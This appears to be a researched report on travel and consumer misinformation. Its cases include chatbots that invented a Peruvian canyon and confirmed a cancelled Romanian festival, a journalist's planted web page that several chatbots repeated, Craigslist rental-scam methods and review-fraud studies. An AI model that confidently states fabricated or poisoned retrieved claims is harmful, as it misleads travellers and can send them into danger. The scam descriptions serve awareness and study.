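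The best-known example comes from Peru. In September 2025, the BBC's *The perils of letting AI plan your next trip* described two tourists who planned to walk on their own to a nonexistent "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in the Andes. Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, who runs a trekking company, overheard them and asked about it. They showed him a screenshot that he called "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives". According to ZME Science, he said that the name combined two places unrelated to the description and that the pair had spent nearly $160 getting to a rural road near Mollepata.

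The physical danger was more serious than the risk of losing money. Gongora Meza told the BBC that people who follow directions like these can end up at 4,000 m with little oxygen and no phone signal. There is no report that these two were harmed, apparently because a guide overheard them talking.

It is unclear which chatbot the tourists used. An entry in the AI Incident Database (2026) lists ChatGPT among the systems allegedly involved, but Mugglehead notes that the chatbot was unspecified. The confusion may have started when Futurism inserted "like OpenAI's ChatGPT" in square brackets into Gongora Meza's general warning about such programs. The tourists are anonymous, so the account depends on Gongora Meza, whose company benefits when people hire guides. That is a reason for some caution, though he had little need to invent a canyon to warn that walking alone at that altitude is dangerous.

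A chatbot that answers only from its training can produce such a name by continuing a sentence plausibly, as described earlier. Peru has a lake called Humantay, sacred valleys and canyons, so the words go together easily. Many chatbots now search the web as well. They turn the user's question into one or more search queries, copy passages from the results into the model's input, and have the model write an answer based on them. Google produces its AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, in much the same way. Searching the web reduces pure invention, but it also lets a false page that ranks well reach people who never open it.

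Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this in February 2026. Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, put Germain first, and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, but Anthropic's Claude was not. This was a single planted page on a silly subject, so it is weak evidence of how chatbots would answer questions about Paris. It is better evidence for places like Weldborough, because no other page discussed the hot-dog skills of journalists, and before January 2026 probably no page stated that Weldborough had no hot springs.

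### The fish soup festival at Jurilovca

Jurilovca is a fishing village on the edge of the Danube Delta in Romania. On the weekend of 5 and 6 September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived for its festival of *borș*, a sour fish soup, but the town hall had not organised one that year.

Tourists told the mayor, Eugen Ion, that they had seen the festival on social media and that ChatGPT had confirmed it. The town hall then asked ChatGPT too. *Turiști induși în eroare de AI* (Sîrbu, 2026) reports that ChatGPT said the festival would take place that weekend, on 4 and 5 September.

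The festival is real. *Event Promotion of Tourist Destinations using Local Ethnical Particularities* (Kandzija, Marcu and Cucui, 2024) compares how Jurilovca and another town in the region promote themselves, and collects published figures on the event. The 2024 edition, on 21 and 22 September, drew 157,000 visits to a village of about 2,000 people, and 220 coaches brought almost 10,000 of the visitors. A chatbot asked about the festival would have found plenty of evidence that it existed and was popular, but no fixed date, because the date changed from year to year.

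It is unclear where the dates 4 and 5 September came from. Europa FM's *Tulcea* (2026) says ChatGPT gave the dates of the 2025 edition, but there seems to have been no 2025 edition. Agerpres' *In Danube Delta, tourism meets debate* (2026), published in June, three months before the coaches came, mentioned that Jurilovca had suspended the festival "last year" because of budget constraints. The days of the week also make Europa FM's explanation less likely, since 4 and 5 September 2025 were a Thursday and a Friday, while the 2024 festival ran over a Saturday and Sunday. The town hall may have announced dates for 2025 before suspending the event, but none of the reports mentions this.

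Travel agencies are another possible source. Ion said that from the start of the summer, agencies had advertised excursions to the festival on various dates from late August to mid-September. Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026) suggests that these adverts probably caused the chatbot's error. Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026) likewise reports that the false news appeared on social media before ChatGPT confirmed it. That makes the agencies a better explanation than an edition that did not take place, but nobody has published ChatGPT's full answer or the pages it drew on. ChatGPT might also have found a much older listing, since 4 and 5 September last fell on a weekend in 2021, or generated the date without any source. Whatever the source, it attached a false date to a real festival that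 was no longer running.

The agencies' adverts and the chatbot's answers may even have reinforced each other. If an agency takes its date from a chatbot and the chatbot later retrieves that agency's advert, each appears to confirm the other. A tourist who checked the advert against ChatGPT would have thought they were consulting two separate sources. When the town hall asked agencies to withdraw their offers, some apologised, some withdrew without apologising, and a few insisted, citing the internet, that the festival was going ahead.

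In *Peste 10 autocare pline turiști au ajuns la un festival*, Brumă (2026) quotes the mayor complaining that no agency had phoned the town hall to ask whether the festival was taking place. Ion called the use of its name to attract tourists a deception. Carelessness is the more natural explanation for the agencies that stopped selling when corrected, but an agency that kept selling seats after the organiser told it there was no festival can hardly claim it made an honest mistake.

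Crowd estimates differ here too. Tescan (2026), in *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival*, and most Romanian outlets report hundreds of people, while Europa FM reports thousands. Coaches carried about 45 passengers each on average in 2024, so ten coaches would have brought around 450. For the crowd to reach two thousand, more than 1,500 people would have had to come in private cars, and no report gives the number of cars.

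The larger figure appears in OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026). That summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, also attributes the misinformation to "ChatGPT and other AI systems", although the Romanian reports name only ChatGPT. It describes "significant disruption" for the local community, but a village that had received 157,000 visits in a weekend could probably cope with ten coaches. According to Sîrbu, the mayor said residents were glad to have visitors and sorry that they had come for nothing.

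### Who could have checked

| Case | Likely intent | Who stood to earn, and how | Who could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin parade | Indifference to whether the parade was real | The website, from adverts and affiliate links | The site's staff, by asking Macnas |
| Weldborough | Careless marketing | The tour company, from any bookings the article attracted | The contractor or Hennessey, by phoning the hotel |
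| Humantay | None, if the chatbot made up the name | Nobody, from the false name itself | The tourists, by asking a local guide |
| Jurilovca | Carelessness by most agencies, possibly deceit by some | The agencies, from selling excursions | The agencies, by phoning the town hall |

In three of the four cases, a business published the claim weeks or months before anyone travelled, and a single phone call by the business would have exposed it. At Humantay, there was no publisher who could have checked the claim. The chatbot's developer did not choose to promote a canyon, and only the tourists and anyone they showed the screenshot to saw the answer. This is the main difference between a chatbot and a website as the source of a fabricated place. Probert could learn from her callers which article had misled them, and Hennessey could delete it. A mountain lodge owner cannot see what a chatbot has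 told the people walking up the path, and there is no page to take down.

The problem is more pressing because many tourists use AI to plan trips. Futurism puts the share at 24%, while Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism at Southern Cross University, told CNN it was about 37%. Hardy also told reporters that about 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. Mistakes include details such as wrong opening times, so the share of itineraries with an imaginary place could be lower.

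Local businesses have started to adapt. The Tourism Industry Council Tasmania offers a workshop on how AI search generates descriptions of businesses, using the Weldborough springs as one of its examples. Better information about real places should help, but Jurilovca needed a page about a festival that was not happening. Ion argued that the town hall always announces the festival, so the lack of an announcement meant there wasn't one. Regular followers of the town hall could draw that conclusion, but a search tool has trouble detecting a missing announcement. A page headed "No festival in 2026" would have given both the chatbot and the tourists something to find.

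## Fake rental listings

People usually lose more to a fake rental listing than to a fake attraction, such as a hot spring that doesn't exist. A renter who pays a deposit may lose a month's rent or more, and a student moving to a new city may discover the fraud only when they arrive with all their belongings. Fake listings are also easier to study, because researchers can collect every advert on a large website for months, then write to the suspicious advertisers and see what they ask for.

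Park, McCoy and Shi (2016), in *Understanding Craigslist Rental Scams*, did both on Craigslist, a US site for classified adverts. The fullest account of their work is a chapter of Park's doctoral dissertation, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016). Between 24 February and 15 July 2014, their software collected the 2,085,663 rental adverts posted in 20 large US cities and checked after three and seven days whether Craigslist had removed each one. They counted an advert as a scam if the home was unavailable or the advertiser had no right to offer it, and the advertiser also tried to get money from people who replied.

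The researchers could not read all two million adverts, so they started with a small number of suspicious ones. They looked at complaints on scam-reporting websites, adverts that Craigslist had already removed, phone numbers that appeared in several cities, and homes that another site listed at a higher rent. When several adverts seemed to come from the same people, the researchers noted what the adverts had in common. One group, for example, gave a Yahoo email address with spaces around the @ sign and no other contact details. The researchers then used software to search all the adverts for the same pattern.

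Some suspicious adverts might have come from pushy but honest letting agents. To find out, the researchers used a program to send the advertisers short enquiries assembled from stock sentences, in 180 possible versions. If an advertiser sent back a rental application form, the program could fill it in and return it. Its emails also linked to an image on the researchers' server, which recorded the internet address of anyone who loaded it. The program sent 2,855 emails and received 367 replies, of which 204 came from scammers. Most of the others came from letting offices. In Computerworld's *Craigslist fails to flag most scam rental ads, study finds*, McCoy said that the scammers eventually "got wise to us" and changed their forms.

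The researchers identified 28,875 fraudulent adverts, or about 1.4% of the total. This estimate of the *base rate*, the share of all items that are fake before anyone applies a test, is probably too low, because searching for shared patterns works well on large campaigns that reuse a template but poorly on a single advert written by hand. False alarms were a smaller problem, as the researchers checked 400 of the flagged adverts by hand and found three that were genuine. *Craigslist removes less than half of suspicious rental listings, report says* (Feeney, 2016) reports McCoy's conservative estimate that at least 1 to 2% of the listings were scams.

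### Three ways to make money from a home

The seven categories of scam in NYU Tandon's press release, *Renter Beware*, were really seven campaigns, meaning groups of adverts that seemed to have the same people behind them. The campaigns used only three methods.

| Method | Adverts found | Share Craigslist removed | What the victim pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned listing | 85 | 87% | Rent and a deposit, by wire or bank transfer |
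| Credit-report referral | 20,656 | 40% | A credit-report company, by card |
| Paid access to a list of homes | 8,134 | About 57% | Up to about $200 to join, a monthly fee, or both, by card |

To clone a listing, a fraudster copies an advert from another property site, often with its address and description, lowers the rent and puts in new contact details. When someone replies, the fraudster makes an excuse for not meeting them; a mission trip to Africa was a common one. The fraudster next sends an application form, which makes the process feel like an ordinary letting and collects the applicant's personal details. The fraudster then asks for the first month's rent and a deposit, which makes this advance-payment fraud.

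The researchers found 22,852 Craigslist adverts that matched listings on five other sites, but a match alone didn't prove fraud, because most seemed to come from people advertising their own property in more than one place. In 2,675 cases, the prices on the two sites differed by at least $300. The program wrote to 2,517 of these advertisers. Of the 237 who replied, the researchers confirmed 85 as scammers. Many more scammers may have been among those who didn't reply.

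The credit-report scheme needs no deposit and little conversation. The fraudster advertises an attractive home, often without an address or phone number, then asks each enquirer for a credit score and sends a link for getting one. The link passes through the fraudster's server, which adds a referral code and forwards the applicant to a credit-report company. If the applicant pays, the company credits the sale to the fraudster. One such company, Rental Verified, offered commissions of up to $18 per customer. Applicants receive a real credit report and may assume that the home went to someone else. They may therefore never realise that they were victims, according to the security company F5's *Rental Scams Are Pervasive Even Years After the Housing Recession*.

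A commission of $18 is small, which helps explain why these campaigns posted so many adverts. The largest used 14,545 email addresses for about 15,000 adverts. It once sent seven replies in 62 seconds from seven locations, and Park suspected a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But the researchers never received a reply from it between 7pm and 9am Eastern time, so people were probably doing some of the work.

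In the paid-access scheme, the advert shows an unusually cheap home, and callers reach a company that sells lists of rent-to-own homes or "pre-foreclosure" homes, whose owners are behind on their mortgages. The company won't discuss the advertised home until the caller has paid to join. According to complaints that Park collected, most homes on the lists were not for rent or sale. One company, American Standard Online, charged $199 and promised a full refund after 90 days, but only if the customer produced rejection letters from at least three of the listed owners, and owners who weren't letting their homes had little reason to write them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later sued the room-rental site Roomster, alleging that it similarly charged people to see listings it had not checked.

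### How much Craigslist caught

Some press reports reversed the study's best-known result. Craigslist removed about 47% of the scam adverts that the researchers found, so it missed about 53%. Money's *Craigslist Only Takes Down Half of All Listings Flagged as Phony* reported that Craigslist had missed 47%, and Softpedia's *Nigerians Are Responsible for Two Thirds of Craigslist US House Rental Scams* reported that it had removed 53%. Computerworld contradicted itself, first reporting that Craigslist had removed fewer than half of the adverts and later that it had failed to flag 47%. The published paper's abstract confirms that Craigslist removed "less than half".

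Even 47% may be slightly too high. Park's dissertation gives that figure in the text but 45.2% in the table, and combining the number of adverts and removal rate for each campaign also gives 45%.

Softpedia's headline contains another error. Two-thirds of the internet addresses that the researchers collected from confirmed cloners were in Nigeria, but confirmed cloners accounted for only 85 of the 28,875 adverts. All the addresses they collected from the credit-report campaigns were in the United States.

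Removal rates also varied widely between scams. Craigslist removed 87% of the confirmed cloned listings but only 33% of the adverts from the largest credit-report campaign. That campaign used a new email address for almost every advert, so blocking one address would have stopped very few of them. A smaller credit-report campaign reused each address about five times on average, and Craigslist removed 59% of its adverts.

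Removing a fake listing does not help someone who has already sent a deposit. Half of the cloned listings that Craigslist removed were still up after 13 hours. In Washington Square News' *Tandon Investigates Fraudulent Housing Listings on Craigslist* (2016), McCoy said that Craigslist could use the team's methods to remove every scam listing the team had detected. That was true of the listings already collected, but scammers who changed their application forms to avoid a research program would presumably do the same to avoid Craigslist's filters.

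### Stopping the payment

The researchers thought that stopping the payments might work better than deleting adverts, which an advertiser can replace in minutes. A company that sells credit reports or lists of homes needs a website, a registered business and a bank willing to process its card payments, and these take longer to replace. If the bank closes the account, every advert in the campaign stops earning money, including undetected ones. Five of the seven campaigns took cards, and those five posted all but 85 of the adverts.

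A separate part of Park's dissertation offers some evidence from another kind of crime. Researchers reported the PayPal accounts of websites that sell attacks on other people's servers, and Park concluded that this made it harder for the sellers to operate and riskier for them to accept payments. But nobody had tried reporting accounts to stop rental scams, and the published paper claims only that it "might" work.

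The number of adverts is a poor guide to the harm they do. Someone who falls for a credit-report advert may lose $30 a month until they notice the charge, while a cloned listing can cost more than $1,000 at once. The researchers were also much better at finding templated campaigns than individual clones. Cutting off card payments might therefore remove most of the adverts they could detect but leave much of the financial loss untouched.

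The FTC brought a case against Credit Bureau Center, which it said ran eFreeScore.com and FreeCreditNation.com. One of the study's campaigns had sent renters to the same two sites in 2014. Customers who asked for a "free" report ended up paying $29.94 a month for credit monitoring. The FTC reported that the company knew how its affiliates were attracting customers, and that two affiliates had settled for $762,000.

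The FTC announced its lawsuit in 2017 and won an order for $5.2 million. An appeals court overturned the award because the statute behind it did not authorise refunds, but later upheld a judgment for the same amount, according to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi's *Seventh Circuit Affirms $5.2 Million Judgment Against Credit Monitoring Business*. The FTC sent customers nearly $1.9 million. A bank or card network could have acted sooner because it doesn't need a court judgment to stop serving a business.

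Cloned listings need a different remedy because the money goes by wire or bank transfer. For *The gift of the gab* (2019), Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson posed as tenants and emailed rental scammers on the UK pages of Craigslist in early 2014. In 14 of 44 conversations, the scammer asked the tenant to prove they could afford the rent by wiring money to themselves or a trusted friend and sending a scan of the receipt. For small sums, the details on the receipt were enough for an accomplice in the same country to collect the money without showing matching identification, so the transfer was less safe than it seemed. The researchers wanted regulators to make firms such as Western Union check the identity of whoever collects the money.

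### What renters report losing

The Craigslist study counted adverts but could not measure how many people had lost money to them. The FTC's *Rental scams hit home with $65 million in reported losses* (2025) counts nearly 65,000 rental scam reports from January 2020 to June 2025, with losses of about $65 million and a median reported loss of $1,000. People aged 18 to 29 were three times as likely as other adults to report losing money, and many young adults said that fraudsters had targeted them in Facebook groups where students look for rooms.

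People who report a scam describe it in their own words, so the FTC used a text classifier to pick out the rental cases. Such classifiers typically learn from labelled examples which words tend to distinguish one type of report from others, then estimate how well each new report fits. They can miss a report that says only "he kept my deposit", and they can misclassify a dispute with a real landlord as a fake listing. The 65,000 is therefore an estimate, and the FTC gives no error rate. It is probably a reasonable estimate, since most people who report a rental scam will mention an apartment and a payment.

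Most victims never report the fraud. A study cited by the FTC found that only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies in North America. Dividing $65 million by 0.048 gives about $1.35 billion, or nearly $250 million a year, but this is a loose guess for several reasons.

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) bases the 4.8% on three consumer surveys, the last from 2017. The figure covers all mass-market fraud, not just rentals. It is a share of victims rather than of dollars, and people who have lost a lot are probably more likely to complain. In 2019, the median loss among people who reported a rental scam to the Better Business Bureau (BBB) was $996, while a survey by the rental site Apartment List found a median of $400. If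 victims who don't complain lose less, the $1.35 billion estimate is too high.

Another mismatch makes the estimate too low. The 4.8% includes complaints to the Better Business Bureau, but the FTC's count of rental scams excludes reports passed on by other organisations, so its 65,000 reports come from less than 4.8% of victims. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the other one.

British estimates of rental scams vary widely with the definition used. Van Der Zee and colleagues cite an official figure of £755 million a year, but the survey behind it included disputes with real landlords over deposits. They roughly estimated £2 million to £10 million a year for fraudsters who take money in advance for a home they cannot let.

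In the 12 months to June 2025, about half of the people who named a website or app in their report to the FTC said the scam had started with a fake advert on Facebook. Another 16% named Craigslist. These shares don't show that a Facebook listing is more likely to be fake than a Craigslist one, because the FTC doesn't know how many genuine listings each site carried or how many people saw them. There is a base rate of fake listings for Craigslist in 2014, but no total for losses, and there is neither figure for Facebook in 2025.

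### A viewing with a real key

Fraudsters get around the usual advice to see a home before paying for it by copying adverts from landlords who let people view a property on their own. The keys to such a home are in a lockbox by the door, which opens with a code. According to the FTC, the fraudster sends the applicant a code or explains how to get one. The applicant finds that the rooms match the photographs and pays a deposit to someone who has no connection to the home.

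Visiting a home can confirm that it exists, but not that the advertiser has the right to rent it out. Some people discovered the scam through warnings posted inside the homes. Searching for the address online can also help, because it may turn up the real advert with a different price or phone number, or show that the home is for sale rather than for rent.

Eric Taylor, head of trust and safety at the rental platform TurboTenant, recommends a viewing in person or a live video that shows the house number and the view from inside. He told Real Estate News (*Fraudsters finding new ways to evade rental listing safety checks*, 2026) that these schemes fail because nobody is at the property. His advice is good against a fraudster on another continent, but someone with a lockbox code could walk through the home with a phone. A live video is better evidence when the person filming can also prove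 that they own or manage the property.

TurboTenant also warned that fraudsters were hiring American freelancers to post listings without telling them that the homes were fake. Platforms treat a US rental advert posted from abroad as suspicious, but one posted by a freelancer in Ohio doesn't trigger that check. The company sells screening services, so it has some incentive to warn about fraud, and it gave no figures.

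### Generated homes, retouched rooms and fluent emails

No study appears to have measured what share of fake rental listings use AI. The FTC's analysis doesn't mention AI, but that is weak evidence that AI is rare, because victims who never saw the real rooms can't tell whether the pictures were generated, stolen or retouched.

Some fraudsters invent a home from scratch. The FTC describes fake listings that have attractive photographs and low rents but are not copied from a real advert. It does not say where the photographs come from. Van Der Zee and colleagues found that the most reliable way to identify fakes was to search the web for phrases and pictures from the advert. This turned up luxury Manhattan apartments that had been advertised again in London at a quarter of the price. The same search would find nothing for a generated photograph, because it has no original, and a language model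 could rewrite a copied description so that no phrase matched.

For most fraudsters, copying a real rental listing is probably still easier than inventing a home. An invented home needs an address, which either won't appear on a map or belongs to somebody. A cloned listing comes with an address, photographs that match the building and sometimes even a key. A fraudster could combine a real address with AI-generated pictures of rooms to defeat a reverse image search, but a viewing would still expose the fraud.

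There is much more evidence about real homes with altered pictures. *It's called StreetEasy, not StreetHard* (Sataua, 2026) cites an analysis by the company Coraly of about 40,000 listing photographs from Zillow, Redfin, Realtor.com and Homes.com. Nearly 11% showed signs of AI alteration. That figure can include photographs of real, available homes to which an agent has only added a virtual sofa, so it is not a fraud rate. It also depends on how often Coraly's method was wrong. If the method caught every altered picture but also flagged one in 20 unaltered ones, the true share would be about 6%.

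Altered pictures can still mislead people. A renter in Detroit compared a bungalow with its Zillow photographs and found that the repainted front and refinished floors existed only in the pictures. Another renter, Joyce, arrived at a viewing to find no fireplace, a different sink and a stove without the knobs shown in the advert. These homes are not fabricated, since they exist and their landlords may rent them out. Like the Christmas market in Redruth, they look worse than their adverts, and renters can see this at a viewing. The risk is greater for people moving from far away. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, told Sataua that such renters might sign a year's lease and be stuck with it.

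AI may make the most difference to the scammers' emails. In the British study, 98% of the conversations contained more than one spelling or grammar mistake. Scammers answered all of the tenant's questions in only 39% of their emails, because they were often pasting from a script. Two signed off with a different name from the one they had first given, and one sent the same email three times. Some described themselves as "God fearing", which would be unusual for a British landlord. One claimed to have booked a nonexistent flight to come and show the tenant the flat.

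A language model can remove most of these clues. It writes fluent English, can answer every question in an email, and can keep the landlord's name and story consistent if the earlier messages are in its input. It could also drop the references to God for a British reader. None of this shows how many fraudsters use one, but a well-written, attentive reply is no longer a reliable sign that the landlord is real.

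The 98% figure may slightly overstate how common poor grammar was. The researchers used spelling and grammar mistakes as one clue when choosing which advertisers to write to, so they were more likely to miss a fraudster who wrote well. The same problem affects the finding that 68% of the fake homes had rents well below the local market, since low rent was another clue. A low rent is still a reason for caution, because many of these adverts use one to attract people, but a normal rent is little evidence that a listing is real.

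Other warning signs don't depend on how well the scammer writes. The scammers in the British study wanted money before a viewing, and on average they told the tenant how to pay by their third or fourth email. They gave the exact address in only 18% of conversations and proposed a specific day and time for a viewing in only 20%, always on condition that the tenant paid first. Scammers can use a language model to write a better excuse for being abroad, but they still need a way to let the tenant into the home. The lockbox trick gives them one, so checking who owns or manages the home is more useful than reading the landlord's emails closely.

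Automated replies also predate language models. In 2014, when the researchers were using a program to write to scammers, the largest credit-report campaign was already sending automated replies in bursts. A template was enough for that scheme because the victim only had to click a link. Persuading someone to send $1,000 takes a longer conversation, and a language model could now handle more of it without a person.

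### Rules on altered pictures

On 16 July 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, proposed requiring landlords, brokers and listing platforms to disclose when they had used AI or other digital tools to create or alter rental photographs or videos. The proposal was one of 23 measures in the city's *Rental Ripoff Report*, which followed hearings with more than 2,400 renters. It had not yet taken effect when Sataua wrote about it on 22 July. Zillow supported the idea and said renters should be able to see the original picture beside the altered one wherever possible.

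California's disclosure law, Assembly Bill 723, took effect in January 2026. An estate agent who uses a digitally altered picture must say so clearly and provide a link or QR code to the original. Ordinary corrections to lighting, colour or cropping don't count. The law covers adverts for property sales, so it wouldn't have helped a renter like Joyce. New Jersey lawmakers were considering a bill on deceptive AI-generated and heavily altered listing pictures when Sataua wrote.

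The link to the original image is the most useful part of California's law. A "digitally altered" label could refer to a virtual armchair or a missing wall, while the original shows what the buyer would get. New York State's Department of State has instead advised homebuyers to look for "distorted or inconsistent details", such as blurry backgrounds and views that don't match from one window to the next. This advice leaves buyers to spot the alterations themselves, and it will become less useful as image generators improve.

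Disclosure rules can do little about fake listings. Someone prepared to steal a deposit is unlikely to label an AI-generated photograph, and a scammer who copies a landlord's own photographs has no AI-generated images to disclose. New York's proposal would also put a duty on platforms, which might lead them to ask advertisers for original photographs, but a scammer could supply the ones copied from the real listing.

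## Bought reviews, from a fake London restaurant to Amazon

People who can't inspect a place themselves often rely on earlier visitors' reviews. *Review fraud* means posting reviews that are bought, invented, or written by someone with a hidden interest in the business. In 2017, fake reviews made a restaurant that did not exist the top-ranked restaurant in London on Tripadvisor.

The Shed at Dulwich was a fake restaurant named after the garden shed in south London where the writer Oobah Butler lived. According to The Caterer's *Man's garden shed becomes London's best restaurant after tricking TripAdvisor*, Butler had once written fake reviews for restaurants that paid him £10, and he wondered whether a restaurant could be fake too. He told Southwark News that he needed an address, a £10 phone and a website to get a TripAdvisor listing. The website offered dishes named after moods, with pictures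 of bleach tablets and shaving foam arranged to look like fine food.

In May 2017, Tripadvisor listed The Shed in last place, at 18,149th. Butler's friends and relatives then posted reviews, one of which mentioned a stained blanket and still gave five stars. Rosenberg (2017), in *‘The Shed at Dulwich’ was London’s top-rated restaurant*, checked the climb against pages saved by the Internet Archive, but most of the rest of the story comes from Butler himself. The Shed was 21st on 2 November, third the next day and first on 4 November, and it stayed first for four days. By early December it had 104 reviews, all with four or five stars.

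The reviews made the restaurant seem real without anyone having to say that it was. A reader who sees a hundred descriptions of dinner assumes that at least some of the reviewers ate there. None had, whereas the Tripadvisor reviewers of Malosso's theatre near Vicenza had visited a real site. The reviews also made warning signs look like signs of quality. The listing gave a street but no house number, which suited an "appointment-only" restaurant, and callers heard that it was fully booked, as they would expect of the best restaurant in London. Butler said that companies sent free samples and that people stopped him on his road to ask the way.

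Tripadvisor replied that the experiment had little to do with real fraud. Its spokesman told Rosenberg that there was "no incentive" to create a fake restaurant and that generally only journalists did. In a longer statement, published in PhocusWire's *Video How to become TripAdvisors top fake restaurant*, the company said it catches review fraud partly by comparing a business's suspicious reviews with those of its genuine customers. A business with no customers produces an unusual pattern. Tripadvisor said it had penalised The Shed, removed some of its reviews and then deleted the listing, all before Butler published his story.

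The point about incentives is reasonable for restaurants, where people usually pay after eating, but much weaker for holiday homes or ticketed events, where a fraudster can collect the money before anyone arrives. Although the pattern of reviews was unusual, the listing still reached first place about six months after it appeared.

### What a five-star review costs

Real businesses have a clearer reason to buy reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and received 568 requests for reviews a day, although many sellers and reviewers belonged to more than one group. Facebook sometimes deleted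 groups, but new ones quickly replaced them.

A seller would post a picture of a product, and an interested member would reply by private message. To avoid detection by Amazon's software, the seller sent Amazon search terms instead of a link. The member bought the product at full price, waited about ten days and posted a five-star review, preferably a long one with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of the products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24.

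Refunding a buyer for a review costs the seller less than it appears to, because Amazon pays the seller most of the purchase price. On a $25 product that costs $15 to make, in a category where Amazon keeps 8% of the price, the seller loses the $15 product, $2 to Amazon, about $1.64 in sales tax and 73 cents to PayPal, or about $19.40 in all. An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost if the review brings in 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40, an ordinary sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

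If *m* is the seller's margin as a share of the price, the seller needs (1.175 − *m*) ÷ (*m* − 0.08) extra sales to earn back the cost of a review. The 1.175 is the full price plus tax and the two companies' fees. When two products sell for the same price, the one that is cheaper to make needs fewer extra sales, and it will often be the worse product. The calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, which the researchers could not price.

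To find products whose sellers used these groups, research assistants joined them between October 2019 and June 2020, chose posts roughly at random, and used the search words to find about 1,500 products. The researchers then tracked each product's reviews, sales rank and position in search results. Few of the products were new or badly rated. When the researchers first saw the sellers recruiting reviewers, the products averaged 4.4 stars, slightly above their competitors, and half had at least 45 reviews. Earlier, unobserved campaigns may have raised those ratings.

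The average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 after recruiting began, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, though some of the extra buyers were the paid reviewers themselves. Ratings began to fall after two weeks. Sales also fell once recruiting stopped, and the products ended up with worse ratings than before the campaign. Only their better positions in Amazon's search results lasted, changing little even two months later.

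### Testing whether the reviews caused the sales

Many sellers cut their prices and bought adverts when they bought reviews, so higher sales could have had other causes. Amazon accidentally provided a test in March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had started buying reviews just before or during this purge got little benefit from them. He and colleagues used 74 of these sellers' products as a comparison group for 1,307 others.

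Amazon ranks products by sales, so a lower rank number means more sales. The unlucky products' rank numbers rose by about 22%, while those of the other products fell by about 16%. Relative to the unlucky group, the other products' numbers fell by about 31%, which is a substantial effect. The 2021 draft reports a "reduction" of 45.5%, but that figure is how much higher the unlucky products' numbers were than the others'.

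The timing is a weakness because the middle of the purge was 15 March 2020, when the pandemic was changing what Americans bought. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected all products in a given week, and they found no similar gap when they tested false purge dates four weeks earlier and later. Those checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but something else in mid-March could still have hurt the 74 products more than others.

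Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of all reviews on products whose sellers were seen recruiting reviewers. Those products also had an unknown number of honest reviews, so the share of fakes that Amazon caught is unknown. It does seem to have targeted fakes well, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, against 4.24 for the rest, and had more photographs, which the sellers had requested. But half of the deleted reviews had been online for at least 53 days, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days, so the seller had already made the extra sales by the time a typical fake disappeared.

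### Inferring fraud from patterns

In the Facebook groups, researchers could observe the buyers directly, which is rare. Two earlier studies had to infer fraud from patterns in reviews.

*Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 US hotels on Tripadvisor and Expedia in October 2011. Anyone could review a hotel on Tripadvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through its site, so faking was much cheaper on Tripadvisor. At the average hotel, 25% of Tripadvisor reviews and 15% of Expedia reviews gave one or two stars. That gap alone is weak evidence of faking, because the two sites have different users and Tripadvisor's may be harsher critics.

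Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap was larger where a hotel or its neighbour had more to gain from fake reviews. A small owner risks less than a company with many hotels, since being caught at one hotel can damage all of them. For example, when an executive at Ireland's Clare Inn solicited positive reviews, Tripadvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. The researchers therefore expected small, independent hotels to post more fake praise for themselves and more fake complaints about their neighbours.

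Suppose, with invented numbers, that isolated hotels get 10 percentage points more bad reviews on Tripadvisor than on Expedia, while hotels beside an independent hotel with a small owner get 13 points more. Harsher reviewers on Tripadvisor would affect both groups, so they can't explain the extra three points. From the real data, the researchers estimated that a hotel with such a neighbor received six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, and that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 Tripadvisor reviews.

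The method assumes that users of the two sites don't differ in how much they like independent hotels, or hotels with independent neighbours. The first part is questionable, because travellers who enjoy small, unusual hotels might prefer Tripadvisor, and their honest praise would look like fraud. The evidence on negative reviews is stronger, since it is hard to see why honest guests on one site would care more about who owns the hotel next door. The study also measures only differences between groups of hotels, so if the big chains were faking reviews too, it would miss the amount of faking common to all the hotels.

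*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examined the restaurant reviews that Yelp's own software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Filtered positive reviews were more common for restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones, and less common for chains. Restaurants that faced more competition had more negative reviews filtered out.

This design assumes that filtered reviews are a good stand-in for fake ones. Filtering errors wouldn't spoil the results if they were equally common for every kind of restaurant. But if the software tends to filter out reviews by people with little reviewing history, and many of a new café's first reviewers are people like that, the café will seem to be cheating. The software could also miss skilled fakes. To check, Luca and Zervas examined businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting, and found that these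 supported the main results. That reduces the concern about filtering errors, although a sting catches only the businesses that respond to it.

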